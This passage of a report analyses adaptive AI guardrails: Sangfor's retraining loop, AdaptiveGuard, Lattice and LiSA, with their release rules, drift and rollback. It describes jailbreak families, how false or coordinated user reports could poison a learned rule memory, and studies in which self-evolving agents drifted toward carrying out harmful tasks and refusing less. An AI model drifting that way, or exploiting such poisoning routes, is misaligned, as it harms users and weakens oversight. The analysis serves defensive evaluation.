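| Harmful | 1,520 | 380 | 1,900 |
| Harmless | 560 | 280 | 840 |
| Total | 2,080 | 660 | 2,740 |

If the new version were trained on the hard samples alone, harmful samples would outnumber harmless ones by 2.7 to 1, which could make it block too much. Adding the easy samples lowers the ratio to about 2.3 to 1 and also trains the new version on cases that the old one got right.

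Ming and colleagues tested this choice on two threats. They report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines misses and false blocks:

F1 = 100 × 2 × violations caught / (2 × violations caught + false blocks + misses)

| Threat | Training samples | Number | Detection rate | False-block rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Full batch | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Gambling | Hard only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
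| Gambling | Easy rates reversed | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Gambling | SESG's choice | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| Role-play | Full batch | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
| Role-play | Hard only | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 |
| Role-play | Easy rates reversed | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| Role-play | SESG's choice | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

The easy samples clearly help. On gambling, leaving them out or reversing the rates caused more than five times as many false blocks. The role-play results support the method less strongly, because reversing the rates led to 30 more misses among 1,260 attacks but two fewer false blocks. The F1 of 89.4 for hard samples alone looks like a mistake, because it equals the detection rate. The other figures in that row imply an F1 of about 93.6, so leaving out the easy samples lowered F1 by about 5 points rather than 9.

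Training on the samples SESG selected worked about as well as training on the full batch, with 32–44% fewer new samples. Every later version trains on these samples again, so the reduction in training grows over time.

### Retraining and the release rule

Each round starts from the original Qwen3 model and trains it on all the data kept so far. (Ming and colleagues write at one point that training starts from the current guardrail, but their detailed description and settings both specify the original model.) A bad round therefore doesn't affect the next version's weights, provided that Sangfor discards that round's data.

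SESG then scores the new version on the new threat and on every earlier one:

| F1 on the new threat | Largest drop on an earlier threat | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | SESG generates new data |
| 90 to 95 | Any | Corrective training |
| 95 or more | More than 5 points | Corrective training |
| 95 or more | 5 points or less | Release |

Corrective training uses reinforcement learning. The model labels each training item several times and receives a higher reward for correct labels. Missing a threat carries a larger penalty than blocking something harmless. If the model keeps failing on a threat, staff take over.

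The release rule can allow a large rise in false blocks because F1 combines them with misses. At v5, the guardrail wrongly blocked 11 of the 643 harmless role-play cases. If its detection rate stayed the same, it could block about 143, or 22%, before F1 fell by 5 points.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a similar problem with a different summary score, AUROC. They kept a detector and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model whose internal activity the detector reads. In the worst case, the false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which at the shop would mean about 150,000 blocked customers a month instead of 10,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main tests, so a limit on AUROC would not have caught the problem. Sangfor could catch it by setting separate limits on detection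 and false blocks.

Rolling back a retrained detector is easy, but it also removes what the detector learned in retraining. If Sangfor returned from v6 to v5 because of some false blocks, F1 on the threat v6 had learned to detect would fall from 97.0 to 68.7. If the fault came from one round's samples, Sangfor could instead correct them and retrain, which takes about six hours on eight high-end chips, but it would need to have saved each round's data as carefully as the model.

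### From v0 to v6

The published history covers six rounds, one for each of these threats:

| Threat | Version that learned it | F1 just before | F1 at that version | F1 at v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | v1 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | v2 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | v3 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | v4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
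| Role-play jailbreaks | v5 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | v6 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Scores on six public benchmarks of general safety changed little or rose slightly between v0 and v6. The method gave similar results on three other base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

A round takes about 16 hours: two for the human work, five to generate data, three to check and rebalance it, and six to train. The two rounds that needed corrective training, v1 and v5, took about 24 hours. When staff labelled the data and retrained the model by hand, each threat took 40 to 90 hours.

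Ming and colleagues describe the new time as roughly a fifth of the old one. That is close to the best case, a drop from 90 hours to 16. A drop from 40 hours to 24 would save less than half. The measurement also starts only when staff begin confirming a threat, so it excludes the time before anyone notices the threat in live traffic. Release review may add more time.

Between April and June, 15 new threats needed an update, and SESG handled 14 of them. That is about seven a month, compared with three or four at most before. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's samples are weak in such languages, and Sangfor's staff took over after two failed attempts. Running the process more often wouldn't fix this, because each new batch of samples would have the same weakness.

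### Whether small losses added up

SESG compares each candidate only with the version before it, so the guardrail could in principle lose 5 points on an old threat in every round and still pass. Five such losses after v1 would have lowered the score on classical Chinese to 71.7, slightly below v0's score.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem, which drug researchers call "bio-creep". They simulated updates to a diagnostic program with a 5-point tolerance on two measures of accuracy. Each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, with the two measures switching places each time. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Both measures kept falling under a policy that compared each update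 only with the last approved version, but policies that compared it with all earlier approved versions controlled the decline.

Classical Chinese is the best place to look for such a decline at Sangfor, because it went through the most later updates. Ming and colleagues also tested each version on 500 attacks that they reproduced from a published method. Those scores can be converted into numbers of misses:

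| | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on Sangfor's own test set | 96.65 | 96.11 | 95.56 | 95.23 | 96.41 | 96.24 |
| Reproduced attacks missed, out of 500 | 57 | 77 | 26 | 51 | 65 | About 56 |

On Sangfor's own test set, small losses did accumulate, reaching 1.4 points by v4, and then mostly disappeared. Before corrective training, v5 scored 93.76 on classical Chinese, 2.9 points below v1 but only 1.5 below v4, so the release rule would have allowed that drop. The score recovered partly by luck, when SESG ran corrective training because the role-play score was too low.

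Results on the reproduced attacks were less stable. Misses rose from 26 at v3 to 65 at v5, but neither update lowered F1 by more than 5 points. By v6, the guardrail performed about as well on these attacks as it had at v1.

In Sangfor's own tests, no earlier threat ended the six rounds more than 0.6 points below its first passing score. The 5-point tolerance did little harm mainly because these losses were so small. A safer rule would also limit the drop from each threat's best score so far, using scores Sangfor already has.

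### Test sets from Sangfor's own traffic

Two of the eight authors work at Sangfor, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The test sets for the six threats come from the company's live traffic, plus some harmless cases that its staff wrote. This makes the tests relevant to Sangfor's customers. But, as in the DKnownAI comparison, it also favors the company's own product, because the product's training data follows the same definitions of harm. Those definitions reflect local content rules. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored 0 on false claims about territory, probably because nobody trained it to treat them as violations.

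How Sangfor chose the cases isn't entirely clear. Ming and colleagues describe the harmful ones as requests that the guardrail had let through. If so, the version in use before the role-play round, v4, should have scored close to 0 on that test set, but it scored 87.3, so the set must include many attacks that v4 could already catch.

A version's scores on the same test sets also seem to determine whether it is released. Versions v1 and v5 first scored 92.7 and 93.5 and needed corrective training, and the published results are their scores after that training. As with Uber's validation pools, a good score is weaker evidence when the same examples were used to choose the version.

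Some sets are also small. The one for dangerous safety advice has only 56 harmless cases, and v6 wrongly blocked one or two of them, so the actual rate of wrongly blocking such messages could plausibly be about 10%.

The three sets of attacks reproduced from published methods provide a more independent check:

| Reproduced attacks | v6 | Best other guardrail tested |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 94.0 | AdaptiveGuard, 84.0 |
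| Role-play | 97.1 | AdaptiveGuard, 98.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 92.4 | Qwen3Guard-8B, 91.4 |

Sangfor's guardrail clearly leads on only one of the three sets. None of them contains harmless cases, so they can't measure false blocks.

Ming and colleagues don't report how often the guardrail wrongly blocks harmless live traffic, and the release rule doesn't guarantee a low rate. On a test set that is half harmful, a guardrail can reach the required F1 of 95 while wrongly blocking 5% of harmless cases. Sangfor has published all nine test sets, so others can at least repeat the comparison.

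### AdaptiveGuard and threats that look ordinary

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, had already built a detector that updates itself, but only when a message looks unusual. It is much smaller than Sangfor's, with 137 million parameters. For each message, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in its training data. This distance gives less weight to the ways prompts commonly differ. A message counts as unusual if it is too far from both averages.

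In a test with 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard recognized 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unusual. It usually needed only two examples of a new type to reach its best detection rate. Its updates train only a small set of added parameters, which helped it keep its earlier abilities. After these updates, its F1 on ordinary prompts was about 85, compared with 80 when the researchers retrained all its parameters.

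Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on their six threats. The false claims about territory and the dangerous safety advice never triggered an update, and it scored 18.8 and 70.1 on them, respectively. Yang and colleagues had trained it to detect the odd forms that jailbreaks take, but a false claim in a normal sentence has no odd form, and dangerous advice can read just like helpful advice.

SESG's novelty score compares meaning and is meant to catch such cases, but Ming and colleagues don't show that it found either of these two threats. If customers reported them, SESG's advantage came from having people who could start a round, and AdaptiveGuard might have learned the same threats from the same reports. AdaptiveGuard received all of SESG's training samples for the four threats it did react to, and scored between 86.4 and 94.5 on them, compared with 96.2 to 98.2 for v6.

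Unusual messages can also be harmless. The published rates imply that AdaptiveGuard flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts as unusual. At that rate, it would flag 35,000 messages a month at the shop. Yang and colleagues updated the detector only with prompts they knew were jailbreaks, so their test doesn't show what the detector would learn from the shop's new insurance questions.

### Retraining without human labels, or without touching the old detector

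*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for regular retraining from researchers with no product to sell. They trained a detector on one month of labelled messages and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels. With the false-block rate held at 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the miss rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as retraining with correct labels.

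Self-training works only while attacks change slowly. If the detector labels a new attack harmless, it is then trained on that mistake. On two types of attack absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks. The data probably also made the task easier, because 3,000 of its roughly 3,900 attacks were variations on 76 jailbreaks. SESG's two hours of human work address the threats that self-training can't handle because the current detector can't detect them at all. An operator could use both methods, retraining automatically for gradual changes and asking people to confirm new threats.

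Retraining the whole detector can also make it worse at catching any of the earlier threats. Lattice and LiSA avoid this by updating rules instead. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, propose adding a small specialist detector for each new group of threats and leaving the existing detectors unchanged. A separate model, the router, selects which specialists check each message.

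On familiar kinds of data, this design named the type of violation about as well as the best single retrained model (F1 of 71.9 against 71.8). On data from new sources, it did better (53.1 against 46.4). It also kept more of its earlier accuracy than a single model that learned one group of threats after another. But SESG retrains on all its old data each time, so that comparison doesn't show which design forgets less. The router has to change with every new specialist. If it stops sending gambling requests to the specialist that can recognize them, the guardrail will miss them even though that specialist hasn't changed, so the operator still has to retest the old threats after each update.

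## Lattice and LiSA: rules learned from conversations and user reports

Two research methods from 2026 change only the text that a language model reads before it judges a message, whereas Sangfor retrains its detector's weights. Lattice, published in January by the company Distyl AI, rewrites the guardrail's instructions. LiSA, published in May by researchers at Google and Seoul National University, keeps the instructions and adds a memory of rules learned from users' reports. People can read the rules in both designs, but a new rule can take effect before anyone has read it.

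### How Lattice builds its first guardrails

A Lattice guardrail is a prompt, up to about a page long, that describes what to look for and asks a model for a true-or-false verdict with a reason. A conversation counts as harmful if any guardrail returns true. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, start with 100 labelled conversations and repeat three steps:

1. **Simulate.** A language model invents a user for each conversation and plays out three turns, and the current guardrails judge the result.
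2. **Score.** The program compares the verdicts with the labels and calculates F1. If the score is below the best so far, it goes back to the best set of guardrails.
3. **Edit.** A missed violation broadens a related guardrail or, if there is none, creates a new one. A false alarm narrows the guardrail that caused it. The program deletes guardrails that never fire and merges similar ones.

Each simulated conversation keeps its original label, although the new turns could make a harmless conversation harmful. The guardrails could therefore learn from some incorrect labels.

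The data comes from ProsocialDialog, a public set of 58,000 conversations labelled for safety. The first draft had 23 guardrails and an F1 score of 82, while the best version had six guardrails and scored 93. On 652 other conversations, half of them harmful, the best version scored 91. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| System | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Harmless conversations flagged |
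|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 95% | 32% | 48 | About 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98% | 50% | 66 | About 1% |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-4o mini | 82% | 93% | 87 | About 20% |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 91 | About 10% |

Lattice caught as many violations as NeMo Guardrails with half the false alarms. The comparison favored Lattice, which learned from 100 examples that used the test's definition of harm, while the other systems used general rules. A 10% false-block rate would still be far too high for the shop, because it would block about 100,000 customers a month. Operators can set Lattice to favor precision over detection, but the paper reports no results for that setting.

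Building the guardrails took 46 minutes and about $20 of model use, so an operator could afford to rebuild them often.

### Revising the guardrails after release

Once the guardrails are in use, Lattice looks for gaps by running a general-purpose safety check on each new conversation. If this check flags a conversation that every specialized guardrail allowed, Lattice treats it as a possible miss. One model then writes variations on the conversation to try to get past the guardrails, while another plays the assistant. Lattice broadens guardrails that miss these attacks, narrows those that flag harmless variations, adds guardrails for new patterns and merges duplicates. It keeps the new set if F1 is at least as high as before.

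The team tested this on 100 conversations about ethics, after building the guardrails on conversations about social situations. Lattice found eight gaps, generated 24 test cases and made five edits. F1 rose from 86 to 93.

This gain is weaker evidence than the 91 above. Broadhurst and colleagues write in one place that they use a held-out set to decide whether to accept an edit, but their detailed algorithm scores the old and new guardrails on the same conversations that revealed the gaps. If half of the 100 conversations were harmful, correctly flagging seven of the eight gaps would raise F1 from 86 to 93, even if the guardrails did no better on the next 100 conversations.

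These conversations are also unlabeled in the algorithm's description, but calculating F1 requires labels. The researchers may have used ProsocialDialog's labels, but an operator has none for live traffic. If the operator used the general check's verdicts instead, a higher F1 would show only that the guardrails agreed with that check more often. The operator therefore needs a separate set of conversations labeled by people.

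### What the general check misses

Ming and colleagues object that an attack the general check also misses never enters Lattice's loop. (They group Lattice with methods that retrain the guardrail, but Broadhurst and colleagues describe only edits to prompts.)

The objection is right, and the choice of model probably makes the problem worse. Suppose the shop's guardrails miss 500 violations a month and the general check catches 60% of them. Lattice can learn from those 300 but not the other 200. Broadhurst and colleagues use GPT-4o mini for every step, so the two checks are likely to miss the same violations, and the general check could catch well below 60%. Generating variations helps only a little, because each one starts from a gap the general check has already found.

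False alarms would be a bigger problem in the shop's traffic. If the general check wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless messages that the guardrails allow, it would report almost 10,000 false gaps a month alongside at most 500 real ones. Lattice would then look for an attacker's goal in ordinary complaints and broaden its rules to catch those complaints.

Lattice also has no matching search for false blocks. If a guardrail blocks a question about asthma that the general check allows, Lattice's definition of a gap doesn't cover the disagreement. The loop therefore searches for messages the guardrail should have blocked, and only false alarms among the cases it generates lead to less blocking. An operator could correct both problems by having people review disagreements in both directions, plus a random sample of messages that both checks allowed, to find shared blind spots.

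### LiSA's two kinds of rule

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) learns from reported mistakes. It keeps the base guardrail fixed and updates a separate memory at the end of each day. A stronger language model reads the day's reports and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". LiSA then merges rules with similar meanings. One of the published rules allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as the date of a conference.

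A broad rule can be wrong for some of the cases it seems to cover. When LiSA finds a group of similar cases with both labels, it writes local rules that describe what separates the cases with one label from those with the other. In one example, telling others that a friend attended a public lecture is acceptable if the lecture was ordinary, but not if it reveals the friend's interest in a fringe group with radical beliefs.

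For each new message, LiSA retrieves at most two broad rules and two local rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt. The guardrail must decide whether each rule applies before giving a verdict. If LiSA has no usable rule, the base guardrail decides alone.

### The confidence gate

A broad rule reaches the model only if enough evidence supports it. LiSA counts the reports that agree with the rule (*s*) and those that contradict it (*c*), then calculates

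confidence = *Q*0.05(Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)).

The Beta distribution describes how plausible each value of the rule's accuracy is, given the counts and assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. *Q*0.05 is the value with 5% of that distribution below it, so the rule's true accuracy has a 95% chance of being higher. LiSA uses the rule if its confidence is at least 0.55.

Suppose the shop's memory contains the rule "Allow questions about travel insurance and medical conditions". Three customers report that the guardrail wrongly blocked such questions. An employee reports that it wrongly allowed one, about flying with a chest infection. The distribution is Beta(4, 2), and its lower 5% point solves

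5*x*⁴ − 4*x*⁵ = 0.05,

which gives *x* ≈ 0.34. That is below 0.55, so LiSA withholds the rule. Other counts give these results:

| Reports for | Reports against | Share in favor | Confidence | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 0.34 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.47 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |

A gate that required only 55% of reports to agree would accept all five rules, including the one with a single report behind it.

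A rule can pass the gate and still be unreliable. With seven reports for it and one against, its expected accuracy is 80%, so it would be wrong in about one in five cases it covered. The model can still decide that the rule doesn't apply, but a shop with a 1% false-block rate should probably set a much higher threshold. Kim and colleagues also recommend adjusting the threshold to the application.

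The gate doesn't cover local rules. If the four insurance reports were similar enough for LiSA to group together, it would write local rules for that group and show them to the model immediately, along with the counts. A group needs only one case of each label for this to happen. Kim and colleagues deliberately left local rules ungated because a gate would hide the conflicts these rules are meant to point out. As a result, a single wrong report can influence decisions the next day.

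### Tests with correct and incorrect labels

The team tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful requests to agents. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days, and LiSA received the correct label for each mistake. The team measured the results on test cases never used for learning. In other runs, the team reversed 10% or 20% of the reported labels at random.

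The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". Each is averaged over the three datasets, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail.

| Method | Correct labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail, no memory | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| AGrail, an updated checklist | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Synapse, similar past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
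| ReasoningBank, broad rules only | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

When 20% of labels were wrong, LiSA kept about two-thirds of its improvement over the base guardrail, while ReasoningBank kept one-third. A wrong label does more damage when rules are broad, because one bad rule can affect many later decisions.

LiSA's gate helps mainly when some labels are wrong, while its local rules help even when all labels are correct. With correct labels, removing the local rules cut the score from 96.2 to 93.1, and removing the gate cut it only to 95.9. With 20% of labels wrong, removing the gate cut the score from 91.7 to 85.4, and replacing it with a gate based on the share of reports in favor gave 88.3. This is good evidence for considering the number of reports behind a rule as well as the share in favor.

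The score also depends on which model writes the rules. It fell from 96.2 to 91.5 when Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Writing rules takes an average of 427 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per report and doesn't delay customers, so there is little reason to use a cheaper model.

However, the reports in these tests covered every mistake LiSA made, including every violation it allowed. The shop's customers would complain about few of those violations.

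The wrong labels in the tests were also milder than false complaints would be. They were made by reversing the label on a guardrail's mistake. With only two possible labels, the resulting report agrees with the guardrail's original decision, so few people would send one and an operator could discard it automatically. The tests include no reports that call a *correct* decision wrong, which is what a dishonest customer would send.

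### Coordinated and one-sided reports

The gate treats each report as separate evidence. If 20% of reports are wrong and the errors are independent, five reports will all be wrong about once in 3,000 times. That calculation doesn't apply if one person sends all five. Kim and colleagues don't describe any record of who sent each report, and they acknowledge that real reports may be correlated.

A system could filter out people who usually disagree with everyone else, but this works only while there are few of them. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated the system that X uses to decide which user-written fact-checks to publish. Its filter removed most dishonest raters when they made up less than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, if they consistently rated helpful notes as unhelpful, they shifted the consensus enough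 that the filter no longer detected them, and the system published none of the helpful notes. Smaller groups could also suppress notes they targeted.

Honest users can distort the rules by being more active than others. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that a small number of users posted most of the offensive messages and that the filter repeatedly caught these users. Rules learned from a log of such messages would mostly describe those users' habits. The study suggests giving users with many filtered messages a slower, stricter check, which would leave the rules for everyone else unchanged.

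An operator could reduce both problems by limiting how many reports count from each customer, although a person with many accounts could get around the limit. For rules that affect money or personal data, it's safer for an employee to read the reported messages first, since reading a blocked message often makes it obvious that a complaint about it is false.

LiSA's counting method creates another problem, because each new rule starts with counts from all of that day's reports, whatever their subject. Suppose seven customers complain about wrongly blocked messages, one of them about insurance, and an employee reports one fraudulent refund request that got through. A rule allowing insurance questions would start with seven reports in favor and one against, enough to pass the gate immediately. A rule refusing that type of fraud would start with the counts reversed and a confidence of 0.04.

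Merging can inflate the counts further, because LiSA adds the counts of similar rules even if those rules came from the same reports. One published rule has 170 reports in its favor, although the longest test covered 500 cases and LiSA received reports only about mistakes. Either LiSA counted some reports more than once or the total includes other evidence. An operator could avoid both problems by linking each rule only to reports about its subject and counting each report once.

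### When rules contradict each other

Some contradictions show that a rule is too broad, and LiSA's local rules handle these well, judging by the 3-point drop when they are removed. Other contradictions arise because the operator's policy has changed. Before the shop sold travel insurance, a rule against medical questions was correct and might have gathered 40 supporting reports. After the launch, the gate would not withhold that rule until more than 20 reports contradicted it.

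LiSA rebuilds its rules from all accumulated reports, and Kim and colleagues don't describe any expiry date for them. The shop should retire the affected reports and write the new rule itself on the day it starts selling insurance, rather than wait for new customer reports to outnumber the old ones. Uber's practice of finding overlapping allow and block entries and having someone resolve them would also help, though Pal and colleagues don't measure its effect separately.

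### Slow drift

Each day's new rules may look reasonable while the guardrail gradually becomes too strict or too permissive. Lattice is more likely to become too strict, because it searches mainly for harmful content that the guardrail failed to block. LiSA could become too permissive if most reports came from customers who had been blocked.

Neither paper follows a guardrail for long enough to show this, but researchers have seen it in agents that learn from experience. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from harmless tasks only. With lessons stored by ReasoningBank, the method that Kim and colleagues adapted for their comparison, GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful browser tasks, up from 37%. When other text of the same length replaced the lessons, the rate was 38%, so the lessons' content caused the increase.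 Most of the lessons described how to complete a task, and few showed when to refuse.

Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. Operators who add refusals to correct a permissive memory should therefore measure false blocks as well as misses.

Drift can be sudden. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fell by 45% after it built up a memory. Another agent in the study seemed stable until its safety collapsed in round 60, so a good result after ten days is weak evidence of safety in the third month.

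Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline, as in Feng and colleagues' simulations of medical software. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safety compliance in each round compounds to about 40% after 50 rounds, although this is arithmetic rather than a measurement.

The shop could test against a fixed set of labelled messages, with separate limits for false blocks and misses, measured against the first approved version. LiSA has no such test and puts the new memory into use the next day, whereas Uber requires a person to approve each change.

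### Saving and restoring a learned memory

A copy of the rules alone isn't enough to reproduce LiSA's decisions. The operator also needs:

- the reports behind the rules, with their dates and an anonymous ID for each sender
- the counts for every rule, including rules that the gate is withholding
- the gate's settings and the limits on how many rules LiSA retrieves
- the names and versions of the base guardrail, the model that writes the rules and the embedding model, along with their prompts

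LiSA uses an embedding model to find relevant rules, merge similar ones and detect conflicts, and its tests used gemini-embedding-001. According to Google's *Embeddings*, that model's vectors are incompatible with those of the newer gemini-embedding-2, so customers who upgrade have to embed all their stored text again. The shop would also need to retest the similarity thresholds, because the new model might group the same reports differently and lead to different rules.

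*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a version system for the memory of conversational agents that would also suit a guardrail. The system adds each change to a permanent log and saves a snapshot of the whole memory under a version ID. To restore a version, it loads the snapshot as the active memory and then updates the search index. The shop should confirm that the index update has finished before it relies on the restored rules, because until then searches might still return deleted rules.

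Telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain point is a poor substitute for restoring a snapshot. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, answers scored 36.1 on F1 with a restored snapshot, but 19.3 with the full history and an instruction to ignore the later part. When asked in ordinary language to go back to an earlier state, ChronoMem picked exactly the right version only 20% to 33% of the time, so operators should use the version ID. They should also export the faulty version before restoring an earlier one, because ChronoMem removes later versions when it restores.

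Some services keep a history for each item instead. In Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, every change to a memory creates a record that nobody can edit. Users can label each record with its source and restore it separately, which makes it easy to undo one bad entry. But to recover last Tuesday's full rule set, the shop would have to restore each item individually. Records expire after 365 days by default, but if someone deletes the memory, they expire 48 hours later.

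Deleting a bad rule from LiSA may not remove it permanently, because the next update can recreate it from the drafts and reports that LiSA has kept. Suppose a group of false complaints on Wednesday produces a rule that allows refunds without an order number, and the shop notices on Friday. Restoring Tuesday's snapshot would remove the rule, along with everything LiSA has learned from honest customers since then.

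The shop could restore Tuesday's snapshot immediately to stop the fraudulent refunds. It could then delete the false complaints, rerun the update on the remaining reports from Wednesday onward, and test the result before using it. The new rules may be worded differently, because each day's rules depend on all of that day's reports. LiSA carries over a rule's evidence from use only if the rule's text stays the same, so some good rules may need new evidence before they pass the gate again.
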